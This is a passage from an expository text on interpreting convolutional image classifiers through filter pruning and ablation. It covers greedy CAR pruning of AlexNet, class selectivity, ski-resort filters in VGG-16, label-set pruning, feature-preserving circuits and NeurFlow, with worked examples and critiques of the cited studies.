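An importance score describes a filter's role in the network as it stands, so it can go out of date as soon as the investigator removes another filter. Greedy pruning allows for this by scoring the filters again after every removal:

1. Score every remaining filter.
2. Remove the filter with the lowest score.
3. Measure the accuracy of the smaller network.
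4. Repeat until the next removal would take accuracy below a floor chosen in advance.

The investigator then examines the surviving filters.

The procedure is greedy because it picks the best removal in each round without considering later rounds. The alternative is to test every possible set of filters. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016) rules this out for VGG-16, whose 4,224 feature maps form 2<sup>4,224</sup> possible sets. Removing *J* of *K* filters in rounds takes only *JK* − *J*(*J* − 1)/2 tests, according to *Layer-compensated Pruning for Resource-constrained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018). Removing 103 of 256 filters therefore takes 21,115 tests.

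### Why the scores need updating

In the four-filter example, A and B can replace each other. The table shows the results of removing one filter per round, with a floor of 75%.

| Round | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Score of D | Removed | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 | A | 100% |
| 2 | – | 50 | 50 | 0 | D | 100% |
| 3 | – | 50 | 50 | – | none | 100% |

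With A gone, the loop keeps B. The choice to remove A in round 1 was arbitrary. If the investigator had removed B first, A and C would have remained.

Statisticians have studied the same effect in random forests, which make predictions by combining many decision trees. To measure a variable's importance, they shuffle its values and record how much the error grows. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, worked out this importance for two equally useful variables, assuming a linear relationship and normally distributed data. If each variable has a variance of 1 and a covariance of τ with the outcome, and *c* is the correlation between the two, then the importance of each is

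$$I = 2\left(\frac{\tau}{1+c}\right)^2$$

In one of their examples, two variables have τ = 0.7 and a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and four independent variables have τ = 0.6. The formula gives each of the correlated variables an importance of 0.27 and each of the other four 0.72, so the two most informative variables rank last of the six. Removing one of the pair raises the other's importance to 0.98 and moves it to first place.

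Gregorutti and colleagues also ran simulations comparing updated rankings with a single initial ranking. In one simulation, six of the 200 variables were useful. When two variables were left, the average error was 0.042 with updated rankings and 0.23 with the initial ranking. They trained a new forest each round, and it could come to rely more on the remaining twin. But in a classifier with fixed weights, a twin's score rises only if the network's answers now depend on it, as they do on B.

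*Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) proposes a different remedy, which is to find all the variables correlated with the one being scored and remove them before scoring it. For filters, this would mean clustering first, then scoring each filter with the rest of its cluster switched off. A and B would score 50 each, C 25 and D 0. These scores reflect how much the network needs whatever A and B detect, but they would be a poor guide to pruning because the network can still do without either one alone.

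Greedy pruning does not always find the smallest adequate set. Suppose filter P is enough to classify images 1 and 2, Q is enough for image 1 only, and R is enough for image 2 only. All three start with a score of zero. If the loop removes P first, it has to keep both Q and R, although P alone would have sufficed. The remaining filters are therefore one adequate set, and there may be others.

### Choices that affect the result

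The investigator must choose a replacement for a removed filter's output. Deleting the filter has the same effect as setting its feature map to zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for a network. Other options are the filter's mean output, its output on a different input, or, as in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), the constant that minimizes the network's error.

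In experiments on CIFAR-10 classifiers, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that replacing a filter's output with zero did significantly less damage than replacing it with the filter's mean. This may be because filters often output zero after the ReLU but may never output their mean. Filter D, for example, outputs only 0 or 5, so it never outputs its mean of 1.25.

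Evidence from language models suggests that the choice matters most when mean activations are far from zero. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025), the damage from one replacement correlated with the damage from the other at 0.988 or higher in five models with means close to zero, but at only 0.54 in GPT-2, whose means often differed from zero. After a ReLU, every filter that is not dead has a positive mean, so the two methods may well disagree in image classifiers.

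Bias and batch normalization can leave a filter active after its weights are set to zero. Without batch normalization, the filter still outputs its bias if the bias is positive. With batch normalization, the value entering the ReLU becomes β − γμ/σ, ignoring the small constant ε. For μ = −1, σ = 2, γ = 1 and β = 0.5, the filter still outputs 1 at every position. Molchanov and colleagues avoid this by placing the on-off gate after the ReLU, where it sets the filter's entire output to zero, including any contribution from the bias.

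Pruning can proceed layer by layer or across the whole network. Ranking filters from different layers together requires comparable scores, so Molchanov and colleagues divide each score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer. *Towards Optimal Filter Pruning with Balanced Performance and Pruning Speed* (2020) searches each layer separately for the right amount of pruning, on the grounds that greedy ranking across layers gives worse solutions. Pruning layers separately suits an investigator who studies one layer at a time, but the losses from pruning several layers can add up.

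The images used for scoring should also be different from those used to test the pruned network. If removing a useless filter changes the answer on 100 of 25,000 images, and each change is equally likely to help or hurt, chance alone will typically move the filter's score by about ten images, or 0.04 percentage points. In a layer with many such filters, the loop will pick those whose removal happened to help on the scoring images, so accuracy on those images will overstate how well the pruned network does on new ones.

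Researchers can fine-tune the network after each round, only at the end, or not at all. Wang (2026), in *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks*, recalculates the scores every round but changes no weights until the network reaches its target size, so the remaining filters cannot adapt to the removals during pruning.

The benefit of pruning in rounds is less clear when retraining is allowed. Janusz, Wojnar and colleagues (2025), in *One Shot vs. Iterative*, found that pruning in one step and then retraining generally gave better accuracy when the pruning target was below about 80%, while rounds were better above that. Retraining can apparently make up for a poor choice of what to remove. Feng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, tested this directly by pruning many different sets of filters from the same networks. The error just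 after pruning hardly predicted accuracy after retraining, with rank correlations of 0.02 for ResNet-56, 0.01 for VGG-19 and 0.19 for ResNet-18. A useful score would give a clearly negative correlation. High accuracy after retraining is therefore weak evidence that the score found the unimportant filters.

### The AlexNet study

Abbasi-Asl and Yu made the most detailed attempt to use greedy pruning for interpretation. They introduced their method in *Structural Compression of Convolutional Neural Networks Based on Greedy Filter Pruning* (2017) and published an extended study in 2021. Their score, classification accuracy reduction (CAR), is the leave-one-out score, recalculated every round. They scored filters on half of the ImageNet test images and measured final accuracy on the other half. For AlexNet's first layer, a round took 45 minutes on average, so all 96 filters took 72 hours. Removing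 up to five filters per round cut this to 14 hours without reducing accuracy.

AlexNet started with an accuracy of 57%, and Abbasi-Asl and Yu set the minimum at 54%. They pruned each layer separately, with the other layers intact. The table shows how many filters remained when accuracy reached that minimum. The weight-based column gives the better result from two methods, one ranking filters by their average incoming weights and the other by their average outgoing weights.

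| Layer | Original filters | Left by weight-based pruning | Left by CAR | Left by CAR with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 88 | 82 | 58 |
| 2 | 256 | 217 | 189 | 153 |
| 3 | 384 | 334 | 287 | 214 |
| 4 | 384 | 332 | 279 | 225 |
| 5 | 256 | 220 | 171 | 176 |

CAR removed more filters than either weight-based method in every layer, which is good evidence that it better identifies which filters AlexNet can do without. The reductions are modest, though. In the abstract, Abbasi-Asl and Yu describe the pruned networks as having an order of magnitude fewer filters, but the largest reduction, in layer 3, was by a factor of 1.79, which still left 214 filters to inspect.

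They report that the loop removed 103 filters from layer 2 and 170 from layer 3, which matches the results with fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, the loop could remove only 67 and 97 at the same floor. Whether a filter counts as redundant therefore depends on both the floor and whether the rest of the network is allowed to adjust to the filter's absence. Fewer filters would presumably have counted as redundant with a floor of 56%, and many more with a floor of 50%.

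Fine-tuning lasted 500 training steps. It kept the pruned layer's weights fixed, updated the next layer, and updated the other layers at a tenth of the next layer's rate. Layer 1 receives the images directly, so its surviving filters respond exactly as they did in the original network. Surviving filters in later layers have the same weights but receive slightly different inputs.

### Did every visual group keep a member?

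To see what the removed filters had detected, Abbasi-Asl and Yu ran a million image patches through AlexNet and collected the nine that activated each filter most. They sorted the 256 filters of layer 2 by hand into 20 groups with similar patches. Pruning tended to leave at least one filter in each group, which they took as a sign that the method removes filters that duplicate others.

Random pruning would have produced much the same result. Removing 103 of the 256 filters at random would remove all the filters in a given group of eight less than once in a thousand tries. The groups average 13 filters, so nearly every group would keep at least one.

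The differences between groups are better evidence. Pruning removed none of the eight filters for diagonal patterns, none of the six for the opposite diagonal, and only one of the nine for curves. Random removal would spare all 14 diagonal filters about once in 1,700 tries, so the network probably depends on them. In layer 3, pruning removed four of the eight dog-head filters and four of the eight blob filters. Abbasi-Asl and Yu suggest that these groups contain redundancy, but pruning removed 44% of the whole layer, so random removal would take three or four filters from any group of eight on average.

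Most of the removed filters also belong to groups that the published figures leave out. The figure for layer 2 shows 11 of the 20 groups, and those 11 contain only 21 of the 103 removed filters. The groups shown for layer 3 contain 19 of the 170 removed filters.

The grouping was a matter of judgement. In *Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks Through Compression* (2017), the same researchers sorted the 256 filters of AlexNet's second layer into 30 groups instead of 20. Smaller groups are more likely to lose all their members, so the number of groups affects the conclusion. A stronger test would cluster the filters by their activations before any pruning, then compare how many clusters survive greedy pruning and random pruning.

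### Colour filters and the classes that need them

Fifteen of the first 20 filters pruned from layer 1 of AlexNet responded to colour, as did 14 of the first 20 pruned from layer 2. The layer 1 filters with high CAR scores mostly detected stripes and edges of many orientations and widths. Abbasi-Asl and Yu concluded that shape often matters more than colour for recognizing objects.

Whether 15 out of 20 is surprising depends on how common colour filters are in the layer. If half the layer's filters were colour filters, 20 filters removed at random would include 15 or more of them about 1% of the time. But even a clear excess would show only that the network can do without individual colour filters. If they can compensate for each other's removal, as A and B can, many could be removed before the effect became visible. Switching off all the colour filters together, or testing the intact network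 on black-and-white photographs, would test whether the network needs colour.

The first version of the study has evidence that some classes do need colour. Most of the classes that did better in the original network than in the pruned one, such as the European fire salamander, the lorikeet and the spiny lobster, have distinctive colours. The main text of the 2021 paper omits this observation, although it qualifies the conclusion about shape.

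When overall accuracy falls by three points, individual classes can lose much more. According to the 2021 paper, the share of classes that lost no more than three points ranged from 37% when layer 5 was pruned to 49% when layer 2 was pruned, so more than half of the classes lost more than three points. The shares in the first version were lower, at 18% for layer 1 and 24% for layer 2.

To connect filters with classes, Abbasi-Asl and Yu calculate CAR separately for each class *c*. If Acc<sub>c</sub>(*N*) is the current network's accuracy on that class, and *N*<sub>−i,L</sub> is the network without filter *i* of layer *L*, the class-specific score is

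$$\mathrm{CAR}^c(i,L) = \mathrm{Acc}_c(N) - \mathrm{Acc}_c(N_{-i,L})$$

The ordinary score is the average of these values, weighted by the number of images in each class. In the four-filter example, removing C lowers accuracy by 33 points on the three "yes" images and by nothing on the single "no" image, which averages to 25. With 1,000 equally large classes, a filter whose removal lowers accuracy on lorikeets by 40 points and affects no other class has a CAR of only 0.04 points. That is no larger than the chance variation in the earlier example, so the loop could easily remove this filter in an early round. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) likewise found that single units can matter for particular classes while making little difference to overall accuracy.

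Abbasi-Asl and Yu use the classes with the highest and lowest CAR<sup>c</sup> as a description of a filter in words. They illustrate this with three of the most important filters in AlexNet's fifth layer:

- Removing the first did most harm to classes with smooth elliptical curves, such as arch bridges and soup bowls, and least to classes such as mailbags and altars.
- The second mattered most for classes with the head of an insect or a bird.
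- The third mattered most for single long objects, particularly musical instruments such as the oboe and the banjo.

In each case, the image patches that activated the filter most showed a similar pattern. This agreement is useful because the patches show what the filter responds to, while CAR<sup>c</sup> shows which answers depend on it.

However, three filters chosen from the most important in the layer cannot show how often the descriptions agree. Scores for single classes are also noisy. If a class has 25 scoring images, one changed answer moves its score by four percentage points, and with 1,000 classes, some will reach the top five by luck. An investigator can check for this by calculating CAR<sup>c</sup> on a second set of images and seeing whether the same classes rank highest. The method works best in late layers, because class names don't describe edge-detecting filters well.

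### LeNet and ResNet-50

Results from two other networks show that CAR's advantage depends on the architecture. In LeNet, a small classifier of handwritten digits, CAR did no better than weight-based pruning. With eight of the 20 first-layer filters left, the network's accuracy stayed close to the original under both methods, but only four of the eight remaining filters were the same. Two random choices of eight would share about three. Investigators using different methods would therefore have inspected largely different sets of "essential" filters, and accuracy would not have shown which set was right.

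ResNet-50 has 50 layers and a more complicated structure. Abbasi-Asl and Yu report that removing half of the 64 filters in its first layer lowered accuracy from 75% to 72%. CAR clearly beat weight-based pruning in this layer when fewer than 30 filters remained, but the two methods performed similarly when more remained.

The later layers of ResNet-50 form residual blocks. Each block sends its input *x* along two routes and adds the results:

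$$y = F(x) + S(x)$$

*F* is a series of convolutions and *S* is a shortcut, which passes the input on unchanged or through a single convolution. In the first block, Abbasi-Asl and Yu removed every filter from one layer of *F*, which cuts off the path through *F*. Accuracy fell by less than 15%, or less than 5% after fine-tuning, because the shortcut still carried information to the next block. When they pruned the same layer gradually, they found almost no difference between CAR and the weight-based methods.

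A filter in a residual block may therefore score low because it contributes little, or because it does useful work that the network can manage without, since the shortcut supplies enough information. In a network without shortcuts, such as AlexNet, removing a whole layer would leave the next layer with no input.

Shortcuts also complicate removing filters. For the addition to work, the shortcut and *F* must supply the same number of feature maps. Deleting a map at the end of *F* therefore makes the addition impossible, as *Exploiting Kernel Sparsity and Entropy for Interpretable CNN Compression* (2019) explains. Engineers can remove the matching maps from every connected block as a group. An investigator who only wants to study the network can instead set the map to zero, which keeps the numbers equal. After the addition, that channel still contains whatever the shortcut brought from earlier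 layers, so activity there does not mean the ablation failed.

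## Finding the filters behind one class or one feature

Pruning by overall accuracy keeps the filters that many classes depend on, and in most layers of AlexNet it still left more than a hundred to inspect. Someone with a narrower question, such as how the network recognizes ski resorts or why one filter responds to circles, can look only for the filters involved. These are often few enough to examine individually.

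### Selective filters

An obvious place to start is with filters that respond mainly to one class. Class selectivity measures how far a filter does so. If μ<sub>max</sub> is a filter's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and μ<sub>rest</sub> is its mean activation on all the other classes, then

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

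A filter whose activation averages 6 on ambulances and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. Selectivity is 0 for a filter that responds equally to every class and 1 for a filter that responds to only one.

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues tested whether selective units matter more than others. They switched off units one at a time in three networks and recorded how much the test error grew. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the increase in error was only 0.10. In an 11-layer CIFAR-10 classifier it was −0.43, so the more selective filters tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was none in the later layers. In a 50-layer ImageNet classifier, selective filters were no more important than others. They concluded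 that explaining networks through their most selective units may be misleading.

A filter can be selective without being important. In the four-filter example, filters A, B and C respond only to images whose right answer is "yes", and D only to the "no" image, so all four have a selectivity of 1. Yet only C has a leave-one-out score above zero. Selectivity depends only on what activates a filter, while importance also depends on how later layers use its output and whether other filters can replace it.

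### Small overall losses and large losses in one class

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured how switching off single filters affected accuracy on each class. In one network, an AlexNet trained on Places (photographs of 365 types of scene), a filter in the last convolutional layer responded to beds. Switching it off lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Switching off a filter for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Switching off any single filter in that layer changed overall accuracy by less than one point, but for more than half of the filters, it lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than ten points.

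When the effect of removing a filter is measured on 365 classes, the worst result will look bad partly by chance. Zhou and colleagues so ran the same test on random mixtures of filters. They rotated the layer's activations into new coordinates, each a mixture of all the filters, set one coordinate to zero and rotated the result back. Removing a mixture did less harm to the worst-affected class than removing a filter did, so the concentration of damage in particular classes is a property of the filters themselves.

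These results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues because a large loss in one class barely changes the average over all 365. Removing a common-texture filter that lowers accuracy by one point in every class reduces overall accuracy about seven times as much as removing a filter that lowers it by 50 points in a single class. Selective filters can therefore rank low by their effect on overall accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found that, in the same network, the more selective a filter was, the less its removal lowered overall accuracy and the more it lowered accuracy on one class. Their results confirm the earlier measurement but undermine the warning against studying selective filters.

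Selectivity is still an unreliable guide to which class depends on a filter. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple model to predict, from a filter's selectivity for every class, which class would suffer most from the filter's removal. On filters from two networks that the model had not seen, it was right 38% of the time. Random guessing among 365 classes would be right about 0.3% of the time, so selectivity clearly carries information, but an investigator who used this model to name each filter's main class would be wrong more often than right. The class-specific CAR score instead measures the effect on each class directly, by switching the filter off.

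*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units mattered for most classes, some only for particular classes, and some not at all.

### Twenty filters for ski resorts

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) combined ablation with automatic naming of filters. They studied a VGG-16 trained on the Places scenes. For each filter, they marked the image regions where its activation was in the top 1% of its values. A separate network had labelled regions of the same images with 1,825 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. They named each filter after the concept whose regions overlapped most with the filter's, as measured by the Jaccard index.

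One filter matched "airplane", although the training labels included only scenes such as "airfield" and "hangar". In a test of this match, the filter's peak activation separated ImageNet's airplanes from its other objects with 85.6% accuracy when both groups counted equally.

They then switched off each of the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer, one at a time, and ranked them by how much this hurt the network's recognition of one class. For ski resorts, the four most important filters detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows what happened when they switched off sets of filters without retraining the network.

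| Filters left on | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the top 4 | 64.0% | – |
| All except the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The ski-resort figures measure how well the network tells ski resorts from all other scenes, where chance is 50%. The results were similar across all 365 classes. On average, removing a class's top 20 filters reduced its accuracy to 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by 3.6 points.

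Bau and colleagues removed the top 20 filters to test whether the network needs them, and kept only those 20 to test whether they are enough. They ranked the filters individually, so they could have missed interchangeable filters such as A and B. But accuracy fell almost to chance when the top 20 were removed, so any such backups could not support the class without them. They ranked the filters on training images and tested the sets on separate validation images.

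On the two-way test, a network that called every scene a ski resort would recognize all the ski resorts but score only 50%. The network reduced to 20 filters scored 77.7%, so it must also have rejected many other scenes. The score does not show whether it makes the same mistakes as the original network, since it could miss fewer ski resorts but mislabel more of the other scenes.

Some pruning methods select filters by their importance to one class. *Novel pruning method for convolutional neural networks based on identifying critical filters* keeps only the filters whose removal would most harm performance on a chosen class. *DISCEDIT* instead removes the parts responsible for a class, to erase the network's ability to recognize it. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this cut accuracy on the chosen class by more than 80% on average, with little loss on the others.

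### Networks trained to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, object that ablation can show only what happens when a trained network loses a unit it had come to rely on. It can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. They added the average selectivity of the filters to the training objective:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha \times \text{mean selectivity}$$

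A negative α penalizes selectivity, and a positive α rewards it. A ResNet-18 trained to be less selective gained more than two points of accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 kept its accuracy when its selectivity was reduced by a factor of 2.5, and lost about two points when almost all selectivity was removed. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested. Further tests showed that selectivity in the less selective networks had not simply moved from single filters to weighted sums of filters.

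*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes that class selectivity in single neurons may be a distraction for anyone trying to understand a network. But the training experiments show only that a network can classify well without selective filters. Unlike the ablations, they don't test whether an ordinary network uses the selective filters it has, and the ski-resort results are good evidence that it does.

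How strongly a class depends on a few filters varies with how the network was trained. Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet with half of the filters in the last convolutional layer randomly switched off at each step. Removing any one filter from that layer then did much less damage to the class it affected most, and far fewer filters matched a recognizable concept. Batch normalization had a similar but weaker effect. A search for the filters behind a class will therefore find a few interpretable filters in some networks and many that are hard to interpret in others with similar accuracy.

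### Reading which labels a filter supports

A group at Bar-Ilan University developed a method that finds a filter's labels without switching anything off in the original network. Tzach, Meir and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced deep architecture pruning using single filter performance*, use it to decide which connections to prune. They call a set of labels that a filter supports a "cluster", which has nothing to do with the clusters of filters in earlier sections. To avoid confusion, "label set" is used here instead. The method works as follows:

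1. Train the network, then cut it after the layer of interest and freeze all the weights up to that point.
2. Attach a new output layer directly to the frozen layer, and train only the new weights.
3. Set all the new weights to zero except those that come from one filter.
4. Run images through the network and, for each true label, average the output that the filter produces for every possible label.
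5. Divide these averages by the largest of them, and keep those above 0.3.
6. Find sets of labels whose images all support every label in the set.

If *a*(*p*, *x*) is the filter's activation at position *p* of image *x*, and *v*<sub>j</sub>(*p*) is the new weight from that position to label *j*, the average output for label *j* on the *N*<sub>i</sub> images of label *i* is

$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{x \in i}\sum_{p} v_j(p)\,a(p,x)$$

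In the last convolutional layers of some networks, pooling leaves only one position per map, so *M*<sub>ij</sub> is the filter's average activation on label *i* multiplied by its weight for label *j*. Suppose a filter's average activation is 5 on cats, 4 on dogs, 1 on cars and 0 on ships, and its weights for the four labels are 2, 1.5, −1 and −0.5. Its average outputs are then:

| Images of | Output for "cat" | Output for "dog" | Output for "car" | Output for "ship" |
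|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 10 | 7.5 | −5 | −2.5 |
| Dogs | 8 | 6 | −4 | −2 |
| Cars | 2 | 1.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Ships | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After division by 10, only the four values in the upper left exceed 0.3, so the filter has one label set, cat and dog. If its weight for "car" were 1 instead of −1, images of cats and dogs would also support "car", but images of cars would not support it strongly enough. The method treats such values as noise.

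Alone, this filter would classify every image that activates it as "cat", because "cat" has the largest weight. In *The mechanism underlying successful deep learning*, Tzach, Meir and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. Each filter's output was highest for the same label whatever the image showed. The network gets the right answer only by adding the filters' outputs together. That layer has 512 filters with about three of the ten labels each, so each label belongs to about 150 filters. An image of a cat mainly activates the 150 filters that include "cat". Each of the nine other labels appears in only about 33 of those filters (2 × 150 / 9), so the total for "cat" is far higher than for any other label.

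This arithmetic also helps explain why ablating a single filter often has little effect. When about 150 filters support each label, losing one changes the total by less than 1%. Tzach and colleagues removed about 150 of the 512 filters at random, and accuracy stayed at about 94%.

The label sets remain small when the task has many more labels. *Towards a universal mechanism for successful deep learning* (Meir, Tzach and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to EfficientNet-B0, a more recent classifier. At its last stage, each filter had an average of 1.2 sets of three labels on CIFAR-100 and 3.5 sets of 4.4 labels on ImageNet, which has ten times as many labels. Earlier stages had much more noise, so a label set describes a late filter better than an early one.

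### Cutting connections between filters with no label in common

Tzach and colleagues (2025) assumed that a filter needs input only from filters that support at least one of the same labels, and cut the other connections. They tested this on VGG-11, a shortened VGG-16 with ten convolutional layers, trained on CIFAR-100. The last column shows the share of each layer's incoming connections that their rule removes.

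| Layer | Label sets per filter | Labels per set | Connections removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.54 | 2.46 | 50% |
| 7 | 2.64 | 2.58 | 64% |
| 8 | 2.17 | 2.23 | 74% |
| 9 | 1.12 | 2.19 | 90% |
| 10 | 1.53 | 3.01 | 90% |
| Output | – | – | 95% |

The percentages are high because each filter supports few labels. A layer-10 filter supports about 4.6 of the 100 labels, and a layer-9 filter about 2.5. If the labels were assigned at random, a filter from each layer would share a label only about 11% of the time.

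Accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.758 after the cuts and returned to 0.76 after a few passes of fine-tuning. Removing the same share of connections at random reduced accuracy to 0.01, which is chance for 100 labels, and brief fine-tuning raised it only to 0.61. Randomly removing individual weights instead of whole connections also reduced accuracy to 0.01, and fine-tuning raised it to 0.68.

The figure of 0.758 is the best evidence that the label sets describe the original network, because the remaining weights had not yet changed. The recovery to 0.76 adds little, because a network can evidently learn to work with many different arrangements of labels. In another experiment, Tzach and colleagues assigned labels to filters arbitrarily before training, connected only filters that shared a label, and reached 0.757.

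Random removal is also a weak baseline. Filters with no label in common may have small weights between them, in which case removing the smallest kernels might work as well, but the study does not compare the two methods. According to the main text, the label sets were determined from the training images, but according to the appendix, they were determined from the test images. If the test images were used, the accuracy after pruning may be slightly too high.

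A further limitation is that the new output layer is not part of the original network. For example, it shows which labels can be read directly from a filter in layer 7, but the original network first passes that filter's map through three more convolutional layers, which may use the filter for something else.

### Preserving one filter's responses

The filter itself can also be the thing to explain. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, look for the smallest part of the network that still produces a chosen filter's responses. They prune single kernels rather than whole filters, so the result is a wiring diagram from the pixels to the chosen filter. If *f*(θ; *x*) is the filter's response to image *x* with the original weights θ, they want reduced weights θ̄ that minimize

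$$\sum_x \big|f(\theta;x) - f(\bar\theta;x)\big|$$

while keeping no more than a fixed number of kernels. Each kernel either keeps its original weights or becomes zero. There is no fine-tuning, so any circuit they find was already present in the network.

To choose the kernels, they score each one by a slope-based estimate. The map *a* below is what one kernel adds to its filter before the filter sums its inputs, and *H* and *W* are the map's height and width:

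$$S = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\left|a_{hw}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{hw}}\right|$$

This is the Taylor pruning score, computed for the chosen filter's response instead of the network's error. A kernel that is vital to the classifier can still score zero if the chosen filter does not depend on it.

Hamblin and colleagues tested 60 filters in each of several ImageNet classifiers. They measured the absolute correlation between each filter's responses to 2,000 images before and after pruning. Three slope-based scores performed about equally well, and better than weight size. In an AlexNet trained with a penalty that favours small kernels, all 896 filters in the last three convolutional layers kept a correlation above 0.99 with half of their kernels removed. When more kernels were removed, the filters differed widely, and a few still had a high correlation after losing 99.9% of their kernels.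 Correlation ignores scale, so a circuit that responds at a tenth of the original strength would still get a perfect score.

The most compact example is a filter in AlexNet's third layer. Its responses depend on 12,864 kernels, but a circuit of just 13 approximates those responses closely. The image synthesized for the full filter looks complicated, but the circuit suggests that the filter mainly responds to a magenta dot to the right of centre.

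### Circuits for different images

The score depends on the images, so an investigator can also look for the part of the network behind a filter's response to one type of image. Hamblin and colleagues studied a polysemantic filter that responds to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines, and found one circuit using the terrier images and another using the metal ones. Each circuit needed far fewer kernels to preserve the filter's responses to its own images than to the other set. The two circuits used largely the same first-layer kernels but different ones in later layers. As a control, they randomly split the mixed images in half, and the circuits found from the two halves were nearly identical.

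They proposed this to test whether a filter that responds to both cats and cars detects one shared feature or two separate ones, the question in the dispute over InceptionV1. They argued that if there is one shared feature, it should be impossible to isolate a circuit for cats alone. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, also use circuits to separate the features of a polysemantic neuron.

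However, another experiment by Hamblin and colleagues shows that a filter can use separate circuits for the same subject. They studied a filter in AlexNet's fourth layer that responds to circles. They drew quarter-circle arcs of many sizes and angles, then found the circuits for two arcs at different angles. The two circuits shared fewer than 10% of their kernels, although both detect parts of a circle. Similarly, a filter for V shapes could use one set of kernels for a V made of fur and another for a V made of metal. Separate circuits would then be compatible with both sides of the dispute.

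### Tracing one class through the layers

NeurFlow combines clustering with the search for important filters. Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*, begin with the output for one class and work backwards:

1. Collect images that the network assigns to the class, and cut them into patches of different sizes.
2. Find the 50 patches that most activate the class output.
3. Use integrated gradients on those patches to score every filter in the layer below, and keep the 16 with the largest absolute scores.
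4. Find the top 50 patches for each of those filters, and repeat the process down through the layers.
5. Divide each filter's patches into groups that look alike to the network, and put filters in the same group if they have similar groups of patches.
6. Link the groups in neighbouring layers, with a strength equal to the summed scores between their members.

The result is a tree for one class, with groups of filters as its nodes. A filter that responds to several subjects has several groups of patches, so the links can show that one earlier filter contributes to its response to dogs and another to its response to metal. A language model, GPT-4o, then describes what the patches in each group have in common.

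In principle, the filters kept in step 3 should be those whose removal most changes the next filter's top patches. If *V* is the original set of top patches and *V*<sub>−S</sub> is the set after removing the filters in *S*, the aim is to minimize |*V* ∩ *V*<sub>−S</sub>|, the number of patches in both sets. Trying every possible *S* would take too long, so the method uses integrated gradients as a shortcut. Cao and colleagues checked the shortcut by comparing the chosen sets with 100 random sets of the same size for each of 50 filters. Removing the chosen sets nearly always changed the top patches more. For single filters, the correlation between a filter's score and the effect of removing it was above 0.6 in every layer tested, but the correlation weakened as the sets grew to 50 filters.

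They also tested the effect on classification for 50 classes in ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet (InceptionV1). In one test they masked only the chosen filters, and in the other they kept only the chosen filters. Masking the chosen filters did much more harm than masking random ones. In one of GoogLeNet's last layers, it reduced accuracy almost to zero, while random masking had little effect. Keeping only the chosen filters preserved accuracy much better than keeping random ones. Adding 50% more filters made almost no difference in ResNet-50, but it raised accuracy by 25% in one layer of GoogLeNet, so 16 filters per step were not always enough.

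A test that keeps only some filters also needs images from other classes, because a reduced network that labeled every image "bee" would score perfectly on photographs of bees. The two-way test that Bau and colleagues used for ski resorts would detect this failure.

NeurFlow is most useful for studying a network's mistakes. Earlier research had suggested that ResNet-50 associates flower petals with bees, based on captions of the images it labelled "bee". Cao and colleagues found separate groups of filters for pink petals, green backgrounds and bees in a late layer. Many photographs wrongly labelled "bee" strongly activated the petal and background groups. Masking those two groups changed the network's prediction, whereas masking random filters had a negligible effect. The masking results are better evidence than the captions, which could show only that petals and the label "bee" often occur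 together.

### Whether the subnetwork is unique

Each of these methods finds a set of filters or kernels that passes a test, but other sets may pass it too. For instance, greedy pruning of the four-filter example could leave A and C or B and C, although the original network uses A, B and C.

Methods applied to the same classifier can disagree on up to about half of the filters they select. Cao and colleagues compared NeurFlow's filters for ten classes with equally large sets from NeuronMCT and NeuCEPT. NeurFlow's sets shared 72% of their filters with NeuronMCT's in ResNet-50 and 79% in GoogLeNet. They shared 49% and 56% with NeuCEPT's. This overlap is far greater than chance, since two random sets of 16 filters from a layer of 512 would share half a filter on average.

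Even a small change within one method can produce a different circuit. Hamblin and colleagues normally compared kernel scores across all layers, and their circuits kept almost all the kernels in the first layer. When they rescaled the scores within each layer first, the circuits kept only 35 to 60% of those kernels. Rescaling preserved some filters' responses better and others worse, so neither version is clearly right. An investigator can run the search with several methods and settings and put more trust in the filters that appear every time. However, this will tend to miss interchangeable filters, since each run may keep a different one.

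### Filters that suppress rival classes

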